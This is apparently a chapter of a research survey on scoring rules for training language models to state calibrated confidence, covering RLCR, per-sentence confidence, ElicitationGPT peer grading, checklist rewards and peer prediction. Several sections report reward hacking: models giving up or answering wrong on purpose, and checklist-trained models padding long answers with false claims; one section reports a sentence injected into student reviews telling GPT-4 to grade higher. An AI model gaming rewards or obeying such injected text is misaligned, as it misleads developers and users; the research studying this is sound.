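In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, which gave the model good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. For the calibration error in the table, answers are grouped by similar stated confidence, and the gap between confidence and the share of right answers is averaged across the groups.

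| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model is a weak baseline because it was not trained to state a confidence. The classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right, is a fairer one. RLCR beats the classifier by only a few hundredths, and on mathematics problems the two had the same calibration error, 0.10, compared with 0.26 for correctness-only training. RLCR's practical advantage over the classifier is that it needs one model instead of two.

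A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful confidence. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% has no calibration error, but a user can't use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, the rate was 69% for RLCR and 50%, no better than chance, for correctness-only training.

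The stated confidences in different answers to the same question are also sometimes inconsistent. Only one answer can be right, so they should add up to no more than 100%. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets. The reward scores each answer separately.

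### Rewards from risk thresholds

The same reward can also be derived from a quiz that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed, and this derivation shows the Brier term's value to a user. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the user sets. At t = 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

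In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on this quiz with the threshold stated in the prompt. But the model refused about equally often at every threshold, and it refused too often even when mistakes carried no penalty.

They then had the model state a confidence q, and let a program withhold the answer whenever q was below t. They rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for withholding, which leaves the cutoff at t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the rewards are

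right answer: q + (q − q²) = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q²

The first term comes from thresholds below q, where the program gives the answer, and the bracket comes from thresholds above q, where the program withholds it. The result is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR thus trains a model to serve users who differ in how much risk of error they accept, with every threshold equally common. If very low and very high thresholds are more common, the average becomes a log score with capped penalties.

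Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics with the uniform version. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the model solved 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after correctness-only training. Its calibration error was 0.18 rather than 0.56, and it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, up from 79%.

They also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. The evidence for this is mixed. Calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, but the trained model got only 5.8% of the answers right. An error of 0.46 therefore implies that its stated confidence averaged about 50%, which is far too high.

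### Exploitable rewards in practice

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026) works out which rewards a model can exploit by getting answers wrong on purpose. The rewards for right and wrong answers can each depend on the stated confidence in any smooth way. If honest reports are optimal, an honest model's expected reward rises with its chance of being right wherever a right answer earns more than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. The model then can't gain by getting answers wrong on purpose if a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence.

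Developers can use this as a quick check. At 10% confidence, the Brier score alone fails because it gives −0.81 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one. RLCR scores the right answer higher, at 0.19 against −0.01. Tan and colleagues also prove that every safe reward is a weighted average over risk thresholds, plus constants for right and wrong answers.

Damani and colleagues found no exploitation on real questions when they combined correctness with the log score, but Tan and colleagues did, using a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and more datasets. The table shows accuracy after training. The modified HotpotQA has two sources removed at random. DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems.

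| Reward | Giving up pays below | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | Never | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness with double Brier | 50% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with log score | 65% | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

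On the modified questions, the model gave up more often when the question was hard. With the double Brier penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. A model that has learned to do this may reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which would look like an improvement to a developer who checked only calibration.

The break-even point doesn't predict well where exploitation will appear. The double Brier penalty wiped out accuracy on DeepMath, including on easy problems that the model could often solve. It did almost no harm on the hard problems in BigMath, another mathematics dataset, although correctness-only training reached only 32% accuracy there. Tan and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

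A developer who prefers the log score can make it much safer by scaling it down. When Tan and colleagues multiplied the log penalty by about 0.19, giving up was the better strategy only when an answer had less than about a 1.3% chance of being right, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. Setting a minimum stated confidence removes the remaining incentive to give up.

A reward that is safe in theory doesn't guarantee good training either. One of their safe rewards, which punishes overconfidence severely, reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems. Honesty is optimal under all the safe rewards, but those that punish overconfidence lightly tended to produce more overconfident models.

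### Forecasts in free text

The same reward works for forecasting questions with no list of options, such as who will win an election whose candidates are not yet known. The forecaster names one answer and gives it a probability q. The usual Brier score sums the squared error over every possible outcome, which is impractical for free text (section 6).

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) solves this by assigning a probability of zero to every answer the forecaster didn't name. If the named answer is right, the penalty is (1 − q)². If it is wrong, the penalty is q² for the wrong answer plus 1 for the true one. Subtracting the penalty from 1 gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, the same as the RLCR reward.

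Developers can produce such questions in bulk from news archives. *AlphaBet* (2026) generated 52,183 free-form questions from the articles of five news outlets and trained a baseline forecaster on them. Each question came with evidence dated more than 30 days before the recorded outcome. The reward combined a score for the stated confidence with a bonus for a correct answer.

Free answers bring back some of the vagueness problem from section 6, because someone has to decide whether an answer matches the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a particular candidate from the governing party a 50% chance of winning and the party as a whole an 80% chance. If the grader accepts "someone from the governing party" as a match, the vague answer has an expected score of 0.64 and the precise one 0.25. Rewarding the most likely answer therefore favors the least specific answer that the grader will accept.

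### A confidence for each sentence

A single probability doesn't suit a long text, which may be right about a person's job and wrong about her birthplace. The developer could ask for a confidence in each claim, but would then need something to score each confidence against.

Wu and colleagues had a model state a confidence for each step of its solution to a mathematics problem. A program combined these into one number, and the reward scored that number only against whether the final answer was right. If the program multiplies the confidences, ten steps at 80% give 11% for the whole solution. That may be a sensible figure for the solution even if 80% is far too high for the steps, and any other ten confidences with the same product would earn the same reward.

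Taking the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to identify its weakest step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, the model trained this way gave a right step higher confidence than a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the product and 62% before training. Calibration error was still 0.26.

*LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores every sentence directly. Its model writes short articles about people, places and other subjects, and adds a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Another language model checks each sentence against search results or a Wikipedia page and rates how correct it is on the same scale. The reward is based on the log score, averaged over sentences.

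They trained Llama-3-8B in two ways. One used GRPO, with a frozen copy of the model as the fact checker. The other used DPO on pairs of texts that had identical sentences but different confidences. The confidences were GPT-4o's ratings in the chosen text and random in the rejected text. The table shows results on biographies, which were not in the training data.

| Method | Squared error | Calibration error | Rank correlation with correctness |
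|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ, which compares repeated samples | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Imitation of the checker's ratings | 0.166 | 0.261 | 0.59 |
| GRPO | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.69 |
| DPO | 0.092 | 0.061 | 0.67 |

These figures are good evidence that a model can learn to mark its weaker sentences as it writes. This approach was also about 20 times faster than LUQ, which has to generate many versions of each text.

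However, the GRPO reward fails the safety check above. In the published code, a certainly false sentence with a confidence of 0 earns 31.6 points. A sentence with an even chance of being true and a confidence of 5 earns about 27.7 on average, because the bonus for correctness is tiny. The model would therefore earn more by replacing doubtful sentences with obvious falsehoods, and slightly more still with obvious truths. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of reward hacking and found none. Length, factual accuracy and variety of wording stayed close to those of the untrained model. But they trained for one pass through the data with a KL penalty, and longer training might give different results. The DPO version doesn't have this problem, since both texts in a pair contain the same sentences.

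The method depends entirely on its fact checker, GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of two people on 312 sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.88, close to the 0.91 between the two people. That supports using it on encyclopedic facts when good evidence is available. But the model still learns to predict a grader's verdict rather than the truth (section 6). GPT-4o also graded the final tests, so the DPO model was tested by the same grader it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues restrict the method to factual claims, partly because qualities such as creativity have no objective check.

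### Scoring the reader's forecast

All these methods attach numbers to the text. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead scores the forecasts a reader makes after reading the text. If a clinical note leads a doctor to assign 60% to condition A and 40% to condition B, a scoring rule can grade those probabilities once the diagnosis is known. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if its texts lead readers to calibrated forecasts.

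Scoring the reader's forecast partly solves the problem of vague sentences. Suppose the writer believes there is a 30% chance of a recession, and the reader must forecast whether one will happen. A text that conveys the 30% has an expected log penalty of 0.61. "The economy will face challenges" may leave the reader at 50%, for an expected penalty of 0.69. The text is scored by how much it helps the reader's forecast, so nobody has to decide what the sentence means or whether it came true.

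#### Training with a simulated reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They began with trivia questions with known answers, and had another language model turn each one into a broader request for a paragraph on the topic.

The first stage taught Llama to express doubt. For each request, the untrained Llama wrote many paragraphs, and a stronger model summarized them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the summary stated roughly those levels of confidence, in numbers or in words. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.

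The second stage was reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes a paragraph without seeing the trivia question itself.
2. A simulated reader gets the question and the paragraph, lists the possible answers that the paragraph supports, and gives each a probability.
3. The model's reward is the log of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer.

The reader consists of two smaller models, one that lists answers and one that assigns probabilities. The second model judges each answer separately, so a paragraph might lead it to assign 90% to each of three different answers. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the total probability moves away from 100%, and they prove that a large enough penalty makes the reward strictly proper again. A KL penalty discourages paragraphs that exploit the simulated reader's mistakes.

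The log score fails when added to a point for correctness, but it is safe here because the reward depends on the probability of the true answer rather than on confidence in whichever answer the writer chose. A deliberately wrong paragraph leaves the true answer with almost no probability, which is the worst possible result.

#### Results with people and simulated readers

Band and colleagues compared their model with another that they had also trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions, but rewarded only for correct answers. Forecasts based on their model's paragraphs were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. This held for human readers on the trivia questions, and for simulated readers on school science and biomedical questions not used in training. Calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, though GPT-4 got far more facts right. The reinforcement learning stage improved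 both accuracy and calibration over the first stage alone.

They also had the model write biographies of 500 people, a task it had not trained on. One biography gives 75% confidence that the engineer Rory Byrne was chief designer for certain Formula 1 teams, and describes his birthplace as uncertain. A language model split the biographies into claims, checked them against Wikipedia and translated phrases such as "I believe" into probabilities, using a list from a study of how people understand them. Again the new model was more accurate and better calibrated than the one trained for correctness. But even the first-stage version was more accurate than the model trained for correctness. Band and colleagues attribute this to the first-stage version making more claims that were correct but less precise. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from giving readers less information.

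#### Later variants

Some later methods keep a simulated reader. LACIE, as Damani and colleagues describe it, rewards a model according to how confident a simulated listener judges its answer to be. Other methods leave the reader out. LoGU uses DPO to train a model to flag uncertain claims in words, while Zhang and colleagues prefer numbers after each sentence because programs can process them more easily. Leaving out the reader simplifies training, but the score then no longer measures whether a person would form the right forecast from the text.

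#### Questions and readers

The method needs questions with known answers, and only the parts of a text that bear on those questions affect its score. If the only question about a paragraph on a new bridge is when it opened, the paragraph's claims about traffic are not scored. Band and colleagues used trivia as a stand-in for the questions people face when making decisions, and suggest that a more representative set would help.

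It also needs a simulated reader who understands language as people do. If the simulated reader takes "probably" to mean 90% while most people take it to mean 70%, the model will learn to write "probably" when it is 90% sure, and people will underestimate its confidence. The experiments with human readers are encouraging on this point, but many of the model's statements were percentages, which are hard to misunderstand. The researchers also told readers to ignore what they already knew. Outside an experiment, a reader's forecast may also depend on her distrust of the text or on knowledge its writer lacks.

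Many sentences remain unscored. The biography test discarded subjective claims before checking, and the Byrne biography ends with one, stating with certainty that he had a "profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. Advice such as "You should apologize" also goes unscored because it has no known answer.

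## Scoring text by the questions it answers

Band and colleagues needed trivia questions with known answers to score a paragraph. Wu and Hartline, whose criticism of next-word scores appeared in section 6, get the questions from reference texts instead. They tested their method, ElicitationGPT, on peer grading, where students review each other's homework and the instructor grades the reviews. The instructor's own review of the same homework is the reference text.

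### From two reviews to a score

ElicitationGPT uses GPT-4 only for reading. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions to one assignment and lists the points they raise. For a proof by induction, these might be whether the base case is correct and whether the induction step holds.
2. It marks each of the instructor's reviews as agreeing with each point, disagreeing with it or not mentioning it.
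3. A program counts how often the instructor agrees with each point. This frequency is the prior, the probability that someone would state who knew the assignment but hadn't looked at the submission.
4. GPT-4 marks the student's review on the same points.
5. A proper scoring rule compares the student's marks with the instructor's marks for that submission. Agreement counts as a stated probability of 100%, disagreement as 0% and silence as the prior.

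This method supplies much of what ordinary sentences lack (section 6). The student can't choose the questions, because they come from the instructor's reviews. Persuasive wording can't change the outcome either, because the instructor wrote without seeing the student's review. A remark too vague to match any point is treated as if the student hadn't made it.

The outcome is still one person's judgment. If the instructor doesn't mention a point, Wu and Hartline treat that as a positive opinion of it, so a student who finds a mistake the instructor missed gets a lower score for reporting it.

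### The V-shaped rule

Suppose 20% of submissions contain a particular mistake. Wu and Hartline use a scoring rule that gives these scores:

| Student's review | Mistake is there | Mistake is not there | Expected score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is present | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Says it is absent | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't looked at the submission gains nothing by guessing. Her average score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5 if she writes "present" and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 if she writes "absent". Correctly reporting the mistake scores higher than correctly reporting its absence because the mistake is less likely.

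The rule comes from Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*. If μ is the prior, and θ is 1 when the mistake is there and 0 when it isn't, the scores are

"present": 1/2 + s × (θ − μ)

"absent": 1/2 − s × (θ − μ)

where s = 1/(2 × max(μ, 1 − μ)), or 0.625 in the example. A graph of the best expected score against the student's belief is a V with its lowest point at the prior.

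Wu and Hartline's paper prints this formula with 3/4 for "absent" and 1/4 for "present" instead of 1/2 for each. This must be a slip, because a student who hadn't looked could then expect a score of 0.75 by writing "absent". A second formula in the paper, for the three possible marks, seems to have two entries swapped and would give 0.575 for the same guess. A follow-up paper, *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), prints 1/2 in both places, which agrees with the original theorem.

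Li and colleagues designed the rule to reward effort. They looked for the proper rule, with scores between 0 and 1, that most increases the expected score of someone who does the work. In the example, a student who reads the submission and learns the truth expects a score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7, a gain of 0.2. If the score is one minus the Brier penalty, the gain is 0.16. The relative difference is much larger when reading provides only a hint. If it moves her estimate from 20% to either 10% or 30%, she gains 0.0625 under the V-shaped rule and 0.01 under the Brier score.

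The disadvantage of the V-shaped rule is that it responds only to which side of the prior a belief is on. A student who thinks there is a 30% chance of the mistake has an expected score of 0.56 if she writes flatly that it is present, and 0.5 if she says nothing. Under the Brier score, with the same three options, she would do best to write "present" only if her belief were above 60%, and "absent" only if it were below 10%. Because the V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper, someone who knows nothing also has no reason to prefer silence to guessing. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule fixes this, though a very small amount would barely discourage a guess.

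### Assumptions behind the proof

Wu and Hartline prove that students do best by writing what they believe, provided that GPT-4 reads every text correctly and that each student either knows the truth about a point or knows only its prior probability. They argue that the second assumption suits peer grading because students support their comments with evidence from the homework. The assumption suits a chatbot less well. If a doctor's note says that a patient "probably" has condition A, ElicitationGPT has to record either agreement or silence, neither of which shows that the doctor thinks A is likely but not certain.

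According to Lu and colleagues, honesty still earns a student the highest expected score if the language model misreads the student's review less than half the time. For example, suppose the model confuses "present" with "absent" in 10% of cases. A student who knows that the mistake is there then expects a score of 0.9 for saying so, 0.5 for silence and 0.1 for denying it. They still assume that the model reads the instructor's review correctly, since instructors usually state their opinions clearly.

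The summary points also have to cover what students are meant to check. If GPT-4 listed only neatness and length, students would still do best to report honestly on both, but they would have no reason to check the proof, because a good comment on it wouldn't raise their score. Wu and Hartline try to prevent this by grouping the points into topics and scoring only the two topics with the most points. They expect instructors to make more distinct points about topics that take more work to judge.

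Another of their theorems needs no assumption about how well GPT-4 reads the student's review. A student who hasn't looked at the submission can't expect to score higher than she would by saying nothing, even if her text tricks GPT-4, because any marks the trick produces are still a guess about the submission.

Asking GPT-4 directly for a grade offers no such protection. Wu and Hartline ended each student's review with a sentence telling GPT-4 to grade slightly higher. The average grade rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the prompt had warned that reviews might contain tricks. The theorem doesn't cover a student who has read the submission and also tries to manipulate the reader.

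### Agreement with instructors and grades

Wu and Hartline tested the method on two undergraduate algorithms classes and a graduate class in mechanism design. They ranked students by their average score over the term, then compared this ranking with rankings by the instructor's scores for the written reviews and by overall course grades. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

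| | Algorithms 1 | Algorithms 2 | Mechanism design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 24 | 12 |
| Reviews | 276 | 240 | 112 |
| ElicitationGPT with instructor's scores | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Direct GPT-4 grade with instructor's scores | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| ElicitationGPT with overall grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Direct GPT-4 grade with overall grades | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Instructor's scores with overall grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

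Direct grading matched the instructor's scores better than ElicitationGPT did in the two algorithms classes. In all three classes, ElicitationGPT's scores predicted students' overall grades better than both direct grading and the instructor's own scores. Wu and Hartline conclude that ElicitationGPT's scores are less noisy than the instructor's, which a few outlying reviews can distort. But a student's overall grade mostly reflects homework and exams, so scores that predict it well don't necessarily measure the quality of reviews well.

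The samples are also small. With 23 students, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. The figures in the table come from the most consistent of four ways to combine the points, averaging the scores within the two selected topics. Without that selection, the average correlated only 0.32 with the instructor's scores in the second algorithms class. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered the correlations in the algorithms classes from 0.65 to 0.18 and 0.11, mainly because GPT-3.5 was worse at summarizing the instructor's reviews.

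In theory, averaging also gives students little reward for learning about one point among many. Suppose there are ten points with a prior of 50% each, and a student learns the truth about one. Her average score rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. Li and colleagues recommend scoring each person only on the point where she expects to do best, which would give this student a score of 1. This gives her a stronger incentive to do some work but ignores everything else in the review. In the experiment, averaging usually matched the instructor's scores better.

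### Fitting a proper rule to human scores

The V-shaped rule treats a typo and a broken proof alike if they are equally common. Lu and colleagues instead use data to set how much each point counts. They look for the proper rule whose scores come closest to the instructor's.

A rule for one summary point consists of six numbers, one for each combination of the student's three possible marks and the two possible truths. The total score for a review is the sum over all points. Lu and colleagues minimize the squared difference between this total and the instructor's score, subject to three constraints:

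- Someone who knows the truth about a point can't score higher by misreporting it.
- Someone who knows only the prior can't expect more from a guess than from silence.
- The total always stays between 0 and 1.

The squared error and the constraints make this a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. The solution also shows what the instructor cares about. On an assignment about the growth rates of functions, the fitted rule's score depended strongly on whether a student was right about the logic of the algorithm, but barely on whether she was right about the clarity of the details in part A.

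They used 22 assignments from the two algorithms classes, with Gemini 2.5 models as readers. Unlike Wu and Hartline, who compared students' average scores, they compared scores for individual reviews, which makes agreement harder to achieve.

| Scoring rule | Squared error (10-point scale) | Rank correlation with instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted proper rule | 1.7 | 0.62 |
| Same score for every review | 3.7 | – |
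| V-shaped rule, averaged over all points | 9.5 | 0.30 |
| V-shaped rule, best point only | 18.4 | 0.21 |

The squared errors exaggerate the improvement because nobody had adjusted the V-shaped scores to the instructor's scale. Even a constant score has a lower squared error than they do. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison, and the fitted rule's correlation is twice that of the better V-shaped score.

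But overfitting could explain much of this. Each assignment had at most 64 reviews, from six to eight submissions with six to eight student reviews each. Lu and colleagues asked the model for 10 to 12 summary points per assignment, which gives the fitted rule 60 to 72 adjustable numbers. The constraints limit how freely these can vary, but they report no test on reviews left out of the fitting. The experiment therefore shows that some proper rule can imitate the instructor's past scores fairly well, but it doesn't show that the rule would predict future scores.

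Lu and colleagues also fitted a rule to grades from a language model, with similar results. They describe the method as a way to turn a score that people can manipulate into one they can't. The conversion discards some of what the original score rewarded. For example, if an instructor gives extra credit for a friendly tone, a rule that only compares opinions about the homework can't reproduce that credit. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways of scoring text, including on these peer reviews, and found that a score can be hard to manipulate without agreeing closely with people, or the reverse.

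### Checklists as rewards

Developers who train chatbots on open-ended questions increasingly use a simpler method. They write a checklist for each prompt, usually called a rubric, and a language model judges whether the answer meets each item. The reward is

(total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items)

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write such checklists for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, mostly from reference answers. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its checklist gives 5 points for the correct formula, 5 for recommending a safe initial dose, and 12 in total for four other items, such as showing the calculation.

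Unlike a right-or-wrong verdict, a checklist gives partial credit, and a developer can see what an answer earned it for. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on a judge's overall ratings, 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge had a checklist. HealthBench grades answers by checklist, which favors this kind of training, but checklist training also gained up to 7% over plain ratings on multiple-choice science questions. The best-performing version showed the judge the whole checklist and asked for one overall rating instead of adding up points.

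According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers now also combine checklists with automatic correctness checks, and one such combination worked better than either method alone.

#### Paying for mentions

A checklist that only adds points is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose an assignment has ten common mistakes, each found in 20% of submissions, and the submission under review contains two of them. A checklist based on the instructor's review gives one point for mentioning each of the two.

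| Student's review | V-shaped rule, averaged | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Names the two mistakes and rules out the other eight | 0.70 | 100% |
| Claims all ten mistakes | 0.50 | 100% |
| Says there are no mistakes | 0.50 | 0% |
| Says nothing | 0.50 | 0% |

A student who hasn't opened the homework can get full marks from the checklist by naming every mistake she can think of. The V-shaped rule prevents this by penalizing false claims. Compared with silence, correctly claiming that a mistake is present gains 0.5, and falsely claiming it loses 0.125. Because the mistake is four times as likely to be absent as present, a guess breaks even on average. A checklist could also prevent this by deducting at least a quarter of a point for each false claim.

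That requires the developer to anticipate the false claims. Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" items, which made up about 14% of their checklists. In a test on HealthBench, removing them left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that language models are bad at predicting which errors an answer will contain, so the pitfall items the models write seldom catch any.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified nearly 13,000 items from another collection of checklists. Items that reward an answer for containing something held 90.2% of the weight, while items that require the judge to verify a claim or that penalize unwanted content held 8.6%.

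They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with a fairly reliable judge. Three stronger models compared its answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these results are correlations and don't prove that the imbalance in the checklists caused the decline.

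Weaker judges also credit items that stronger models reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the newly credited medical items early on and 65% by the end. Often the rejected item required two things and the answer supplied only one.

#### Missing the point that matters

Adding up points also lets an answer make up for failing a critical item by meeting easy ones. In the bicarbonate example, an answer that recommends a dangerous dose but meets every other item still earns 17 of the 22 points.

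*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this incentive by editing answers to 300 medical cases from a model not yet trained on checklists. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the checklist reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. After training on such checklists, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's detailed checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

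The paper's remedy is to sort the items into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every item in it. If an answer has an even chance of meeting each of two other items in a group, meeting a third adds only a quarter of the group's credit on average. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. These changes raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the checklist score to 35.0. Grouping the original items without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss, so adding up points was part of the cause. But the model still did much worse on the physicians' criteria than before training. Additive checklists don't always cause this kind of loss. On writing tasks, two judges who saw no checklist preferred the model trained on them in nearly every comparison.

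*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead removes a random share of the items at each training step, so that a model can't easily learn one template that satisfies the whole list. If the items have equal weight, this doesn't change the average reward for any answer, so a model can still raise its reward by naming everything.

Replacing the checklist with a proper scoring rule is difficult because a checklist based on one good answer contains only things that belong in the answer. Every item therefore has a prior of 100%, and mentioning it is always right. ElicitationGPT gets informative priors because the instructor reviewed several submissions to the same assignment and found different mistakes in them. To train a medical chatbot this way, a developer would need groups of similar cases with a reference answer for each, and the right advice would have to vary within a group. For example, a group could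 consist of babies with fevers, only some of whom need emergency care. Wu and Hartline suggest that their scores could improve language model training, but they didn't try it.

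## Scoring text against other reports when there is no answer key

ElicitationGPT compares a student's review with an instructor's (section 8). Often there is no instructor's review, only what other people or models wrote about the same thing. Peer prediction scores each report by how well it predicts another report. Nobody has to know the truth, but the two writers must have looked at the same thing independently.

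### From a peer's answer to a peer's text

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the method in 2005 for simple reports such as "good" or "bad". As Lu, Xu and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), the scorer uses one person's report to predict the probability of a peer's report, then grades that prediction with the log score. The peer's report serves as the outcome, as the weather did in section 1.

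Suppose inspectors report a crack in 20% of bridges. When one inspector finds a crack, a second inspector of the same bridge reports one 70% of the time. When the first finds none, the second reports one 7.5% of the time. Written as a reward, an inspector's log score is log p(peer's report, given hers). The scorer can also subtract the log score of a forecast made without reading her report:

score = log p(peer's report, given hers) − log p(peer's report)

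She can't influence the second term, so subtracting it doesn't change which report is best for her, but it does give an empty report a score of zero.

| Inspector's report | Peer reports a crack | Peer reports no crack |
|---|---|---|
| Crack | 1.25 | −0.98 |
| No crack | −0.98 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

An inspector who found a crack expects a score of 0.58 for reporting it and −0.64 for denying it. One who found no crack expects 0.06 for saying so and −0.81 for falsely reporting one. One who never visited the bridge expects −0.08 if she guesses "no crack" and −0.53 if she guesses "crack", so her best option is to file nothing.

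The score can also reward honest doubt. Suppose an inspector sees a line that is equally likely to be a scratch or a crack, and so gives a 39% chance that her peer will report a crack. If "possibly a crack" leads the scorer to predict 39%, her expected score is 0.09 for writing that, −0.12 for a flat "crack" and −0.29 for a flat "no crack". This works only if the scorer assigns "possibly" the same meaning she does.

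The scorer also needs to know the three percentages in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by also asking people how others will answer. Besides a score for that prediction, each answer earns

log(share of people who gave it / share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric average. Take the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 65% say yes, but people predicted that 80% would. "Yes" earns log(65/80), or −0.21, and "no" earns log(35/20), or 0.56. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect others to get it wrong, which is why "no" is more common than predicted.

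Neither method extends easily to text, because people can't state in advance how likely a peer is to write each possible paragraph. A language model can supply these probabilities, since it assigns one to any text.

### Why rewriting a report can't add information

If the inspectors are honest, their average score is 0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8 × 0.06, or about 0.165. This is the mutual information between the two reports, a measure of how much knowing one tells about the other. In general it is the average of

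log(p(both reports) / (p(first report) × p(second report)))

and it is zero when the reports are unrelated.

Suppose an inspector rewrites her report without looking at the bridge again. Anyone who has the original could produce the new version by the same procedure, so the new version can't be a better guide to the peer's report. The mutual information between her report and the peer's therefore can't rise, a result called the data-processing inequality. If she reverses a random 10% of her verdicts, for example, the mutual information falls from 0.165 to 0.093.

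The inequality doesn't guarantee that a dishonest rewrite lowers mutual information. If she reverses every verdict, the mutual information stays at 0.165, because a reader who knew about the reversal could undo it. A scorer who takes her words at face value would penalize her, but one who measures only mutual information would not.

It also doesn't cover material from outside the report. If a reviewer restates a paper's abstract, her review better predicts other reviews that restate it, even though she has added no judgment of her own.

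### Language models as predictors

Lu and colleagues' generative peer prediction mechanism (GPPM) uses a language model to estimate how likely the peer's review is, given the review being scored. GPT-4 first summarizes both reviews in a standard format, so that similar writing styles don't count as agreement. Llama 2 then computes the probability of the peer's summary word by word.

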